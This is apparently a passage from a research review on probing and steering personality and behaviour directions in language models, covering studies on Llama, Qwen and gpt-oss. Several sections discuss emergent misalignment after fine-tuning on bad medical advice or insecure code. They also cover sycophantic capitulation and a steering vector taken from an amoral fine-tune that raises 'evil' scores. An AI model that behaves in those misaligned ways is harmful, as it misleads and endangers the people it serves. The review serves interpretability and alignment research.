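Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain every answer. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations served as a description. The researchers then asked the model ten ordinary questions with each description in the prompt, and used linear regression to find the directions that best predicted the scores.

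The readings were tested on prompts with adjectives that indicate a high or low level of each trait. The projections separated the high prompts from the low ones cleanly, most clearly in the middle to late layers. This shows that the directions detect a personality described in the prompt, but not that they track one the model shows unprompted.

In a narrow task, the model had to pick the five statements that fitted it best from five extraverted and five introverted ones, and steering moved its choices from one set to the other. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect at any strength. In open-ended answers, such as a reply to an unhappy customer, Frising and Balcells saw little change. They read these answers but didn't score them, and they point out that personality may show only faintly in such text.

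Readings and steering disagree more sharply in the same study across different ways of computing a direction. The researchers computed three versions of each direction, from activations averaged over the prompt, averaged over the answer, and taken at the last prompt token. The adjective test demonstrated a reading for the last-token directions, but the last-token direction for extraversion failed to steer reliably even in the forced choice. The prompt-average direction steered best.

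In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) reports a similar split in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Yap wrote pairs of prompts meant to bring out high or low levels of five traits that matter in AI agents, trained linear probes to tell the two levels apart, and converted the probes into residual-stream directions. At the same layer, the probe for risk calibration (willingness to try new approaches and tolerate uncertainty) explained 79.5% of the variance in the labels, and the probe for eagerness to use tools explained 79.2%.

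Yap then ran the model in 50 scenarios where it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Without steering, it mostly asked for help. Steering along the tool-use direction increased its other actions by 0.39 standard deviations. Steering along the risk direction made it ask for help less but, according to Yap, didn't make it do anything else instead. Yap concludes that the risk direction predicts the trait without causing it.

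The comparison is only suggestive. With 50 scenarios, an effect of 0.39 has a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 0.8, so it isn't clearly different from zero. Yap's comparison across traits also lists an increase of 0.26 for the risk direction on the same count of actions, which conflicts with the claim that there was no increase. Steering with the risk direction did change tool use, since the model used no tools in 70% of scenarios, against 38% without steering, but the push may simply have disrupted the model. The deference direction is better evidence that probe accuracy doesn't predict steering effects, because its probe explained only 73.7% of the variance but the direction increased other actions by 0.80. None of these probes shows that a direction tracks unprompted behaviour, because their labels describe the prompts and not what the model did.

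Yap found that steering towards autonomy worked when applied only while the model processed the prompt (an effect of 0.61), but not when applied only while the model wrote its response (0.02). A reading averaged over response tokens might therefore come too late to show what determined the behaviour, at least in this model, which has an unusual design with recurrent layers.

### Why the best reading steers poorly

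Both studies used directions fitted to predict labels, and Sadeghi and Becker show why such directions tend to steer badly. They built a series of directions that runs from the probe to the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the direction moves from the probe to the mean difference. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with a mean difference of (3, 4) and variances of 9 and 1, the probe's second coordinate is 12 times its first. The ratio falls to about 3.1 at $\lambda = 5$ and is 1.3 for the mean difference.

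Sadeghi and Becker compared these directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They adjusted every push so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, directions near the probe end gave the best readings, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Directions closer to the mean difference steered best. For truthfulness, the direction with the best reading had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, though for sentiment it steered about as well as the mean difference.

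So when researchers choose a direction for its accuracy, we should expect strong readings but weak steering. Weak steering along such a direction doesn't show that steering along the mean difference for the same trait would fail, and Yap acknowledges not having tried the mean difference. Steering Gemma's residual stream along a near-perfect probe for capitulation likewise failed to reduce capitulation.

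The choice of direction doesn't explain every failure. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of finding a direction for correct answers, including the probe and the mean difference, but steering with them didn't consistently change the success rate. The evaluations were small, and correctness is an odd target because steering can't supply a fact the model never learned.

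### Steering gains across 53 traits

The audit by Zeng and colleagues measures steering but takes no readings. For each of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, a judge scored the unsteered model and the model under increasingly strong steering. The gain is the rise in score from no steering to the strongest push:

| Domain | Traits | Shown by default, Qwen3-8B | Mean gain, Qwen3-8B | Shown by default, gpt-oss-20b | Mean gain, gpt-oss-20b |
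|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General style and character | 19 | 3 | 21.4 | 7 | 11.3 |
| Clinician | 17 | 6 | 18.4 | 6 | 11.6 |
| Primary-school teacher | 8 | 6 | 8.1 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Agent carrying out tasks | 9 | 9 | 3.8 | 9 | 2.4 |

The figures for general traits in gpt-oss-20b exclude evil. The traits that gained most included hyperbole, impoliteness and hallucination in Qwen3-8B, and hyperbole, playfulness and sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b.

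Much of this pattern follows from the scale. A trait that scores 92 without steering can gain at most 8 points. Feng and colleagues saw the same ceiling for dependability. To see how strong the effect can be, suppose the score depends on an underlying tendency $z$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A push that adds 4 to $z$ raises a rare trait from 5 to 73 if $z$ starts at −3, and a default trait from 95 to almost 100 if $z$ starts at 3. The gains are 68 and 5 points, although the direction has the same effect on the tendency in both cases.

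Default traits gain little from steering partly because a small gain is part of their definition. Zeng and colleagues could reproduce about 90% of their labels from the unsteered score alone. Steering away from a default trait would be more informative, since the score has plenty of room to fall, but they didn't do this systematically.

The steering gain is therefore a poor measure of how often a model shows a trait unprompted, which the unsteered score already measures. Evil is the clearest case. Although gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil examples, Zeng and colleagues obtained a direction from a version fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding that direction to the original model raised the average evil score to 62, even though evil is almost absent from the model's normal behaviour.

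The gain from steering also does not show whether the projection tracks the trait. Steering may greatly increase a rare trait even if the trait's projection hardly varies between ordinary prompts.

Some measurements of a direction also fail to predict steering. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built directions for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The separation between the positive and negative examples used to build a direction had a correlation of −0.045 with the trait score under steering. This doesn't contradict the 0.85 from the emotion experiment, because the two studies compared different things. Bas and Novak measured separation on the examples that defined the direction, and their trait score includes whatever the model would have shown without steering. The emotion experiment took readings from new text and compared them with the change in behaviour.

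### Other ways to get the same results

Readings along a direction can track a trait even when adding the direction doesn't change that trait, because the two can share a cause. If hostile replies also tend to be short, a direction for shortness will have higher readings on hostile replies, but adding it will only make replies shorter. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) acknowledges this risk for its own misalignment direction, which may also encode the content or style of the responses.

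A common cause can also hide a real effect. Suppose a model's hostility score is 10 times its anger reading, minus a penalty for caution. With calm users the reading is 1 and the penalty is 0, so the score is 10. With angry users the reading is 3 and the penalty is 20, so the score is again 10. The reading doesn't track hostility across these conversations, yet raising it by 1 would add 10 points to the score in either case. Comparing conversations with similarly angry users would reveal the connection.

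Pushing activations beyond their natural range can make steering results misleading in two ways. A large push may create a trait through a pathway that ordinary activations never use, so the direction steers the model without tracking its unprompted behaviour. It may also garble the text, so a direction that the model does use seems not to steer it. Bas and Novak found that as pushes grew, trait scores rose and then fell, while coherence dropped steadily towards zero.

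Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether steering changes trait scores just by disrupting the model. They added random vectors and vectors built from shuffled labels at the same strength as the trait vectors. Both left trait scores almost unchanged, and the trait vectors had 3 to 10 times as much effect. Zeng and colleagues ran no such controls. Random vectors can't rule out that steering works through an unusual pathway that only the trait direction activates. To rule that out, researchers need to keep steering within the range of projections that the model produces without it.

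When the same judge helps define a direction and scores the model's behaviour, the direction can appear to both track a trait and control it. If the judge scores effusive language as warmth, the direction will partly capture effusiveness. Readings will then follow the judge's scores, and steering will raise them, even if the model treats no one more kindly. Steering with Sun and Zhang's forgiveness direction raised the judge's ratings while the model's choices became less forgiving.

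The judge can also make a direction appear to steer a trait without tracking it. If the judge detects only blatant hostility, it will score every ordinary reply near 0, and no reading can correlate with a score that doesn't vary. Steering then makes the hostility blatant, and the score jumps. In the 53-trait audit, the judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under study. Its scores followed the same trends as GPT-4.1-mini's on a third model, but only for three traits.

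### Removing the natural variation

Steering adds variation that the model didn't produce. A more direct test removes the variation it did produce and checks whether unprompted expression falls. At a chosen layer, the researcher sets every activation's projection to a fixed value $m$ and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v - m)\,\hat v$$

For example, the activation (5, 1.5) has a projection of 4.2 onto (0.6, 0.8). If $m$ is 3.2, the activation becomes (4.4, 0.7), and its projection is now 3.2.

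A good choice for $m$ is the average projection of responses without the trait. If the model uses the direction, trait expression should then fall, especially on prompts where the reading was high. If the direction only correlates with the trait, or steers it through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, expression should hardly change. A null result is less decisive, because the model may carry the same information along several directions.

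Researchers more often set $m$ to 0, which they call ablation. This is riskier because it can change the projections far more than removing the differences between them does. If natural projections run from 20 to 24, for example, removing the differences moves each one by at most 4, but setting them to 0 moves each one by at least 20.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran an ablation of this kind on Qwen2.5-32B after fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions 21.4% of the time without being told to misbehave. They computed a direction from the difference between its misaligned and aligned answers, and removing it across a band of layers cut the rate to 9.8%, with the answers about as coherent as before. A random change of the same size left the rate near 22%, and removing a direction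 taken from a model trained on insecure code didn't eliminate the behaviour either.

With 800 answers per condition, chance can't plausibly explain the fall, and the controls rule out general damage. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model uses the direction. About half of the misalignment remained, so the model must also have other ways of producing it. Removing the direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1%, but it also made answers less coherent, and incoherent answers don't count as misaligned.

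Ablation removes both the average shift caused by fine-tuning and the differences between the model's answers, so the test doesn't separate the two. Setting $m$ to the original model's average would undo only the average shift, while setting it to the fine-tuned model's average would remove only the differences between answers, which a reading would have to track.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), had a larger effect. Removing a mean-difference direction at every layer reduced a misaligned model's misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%. But that direction came from comparing the misaligned model with the model before fine-tuning, so removing it may partly undo the fine-tuning, regardless of what the model learned. Removing the shift produced by a harmless fine-tuning run would be a useful control.

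Drake and Eberstadt also measured shifts in versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained on the same insecure code by different methods. The cosine is between the fine-tuning shift and the misalignment direction:

| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter of rank 1 | 10.4% | 0.17 |
| Adapter of rank 32 | 5.1% | 0.11 |
| Adapter of rank 64 | 1.3% | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

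The order is the same in both columns, and differences between datasets can't explain this. But there are only four models, and the direction came from adapter-trained models. Full fine-tuning on secure code also gave a negative cosine, so the sign in the last row reflects the training method, not the insecure code.

Suppressing the direction during training had the opposite effect from removing it afterwards. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from its misalignment direction while it trained on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate afterwards rose from 24% to 50%. They suggest that training compensates for the steering. For example, if fitting the data requires a projection of 3 and steering subtracts 2, training produces weights that give 5, and the projection stays at 5 when the steering stops. The result supports the view that the model uses the direction,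 but testing the effect of removing it requires intervening on the finished model.

These removal tests used models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. For sycophancy in ordinary models, the closest result is a small drop in answer flips after researchers removed a capitulation direction. In a full test, researchers would measure the projection onto the direction before each reply, set it to the average for replies without the trait, and sample new replies to the same prompts. If the direction drives the behaviour, replies should improve most on the prompts with the highest original readings.
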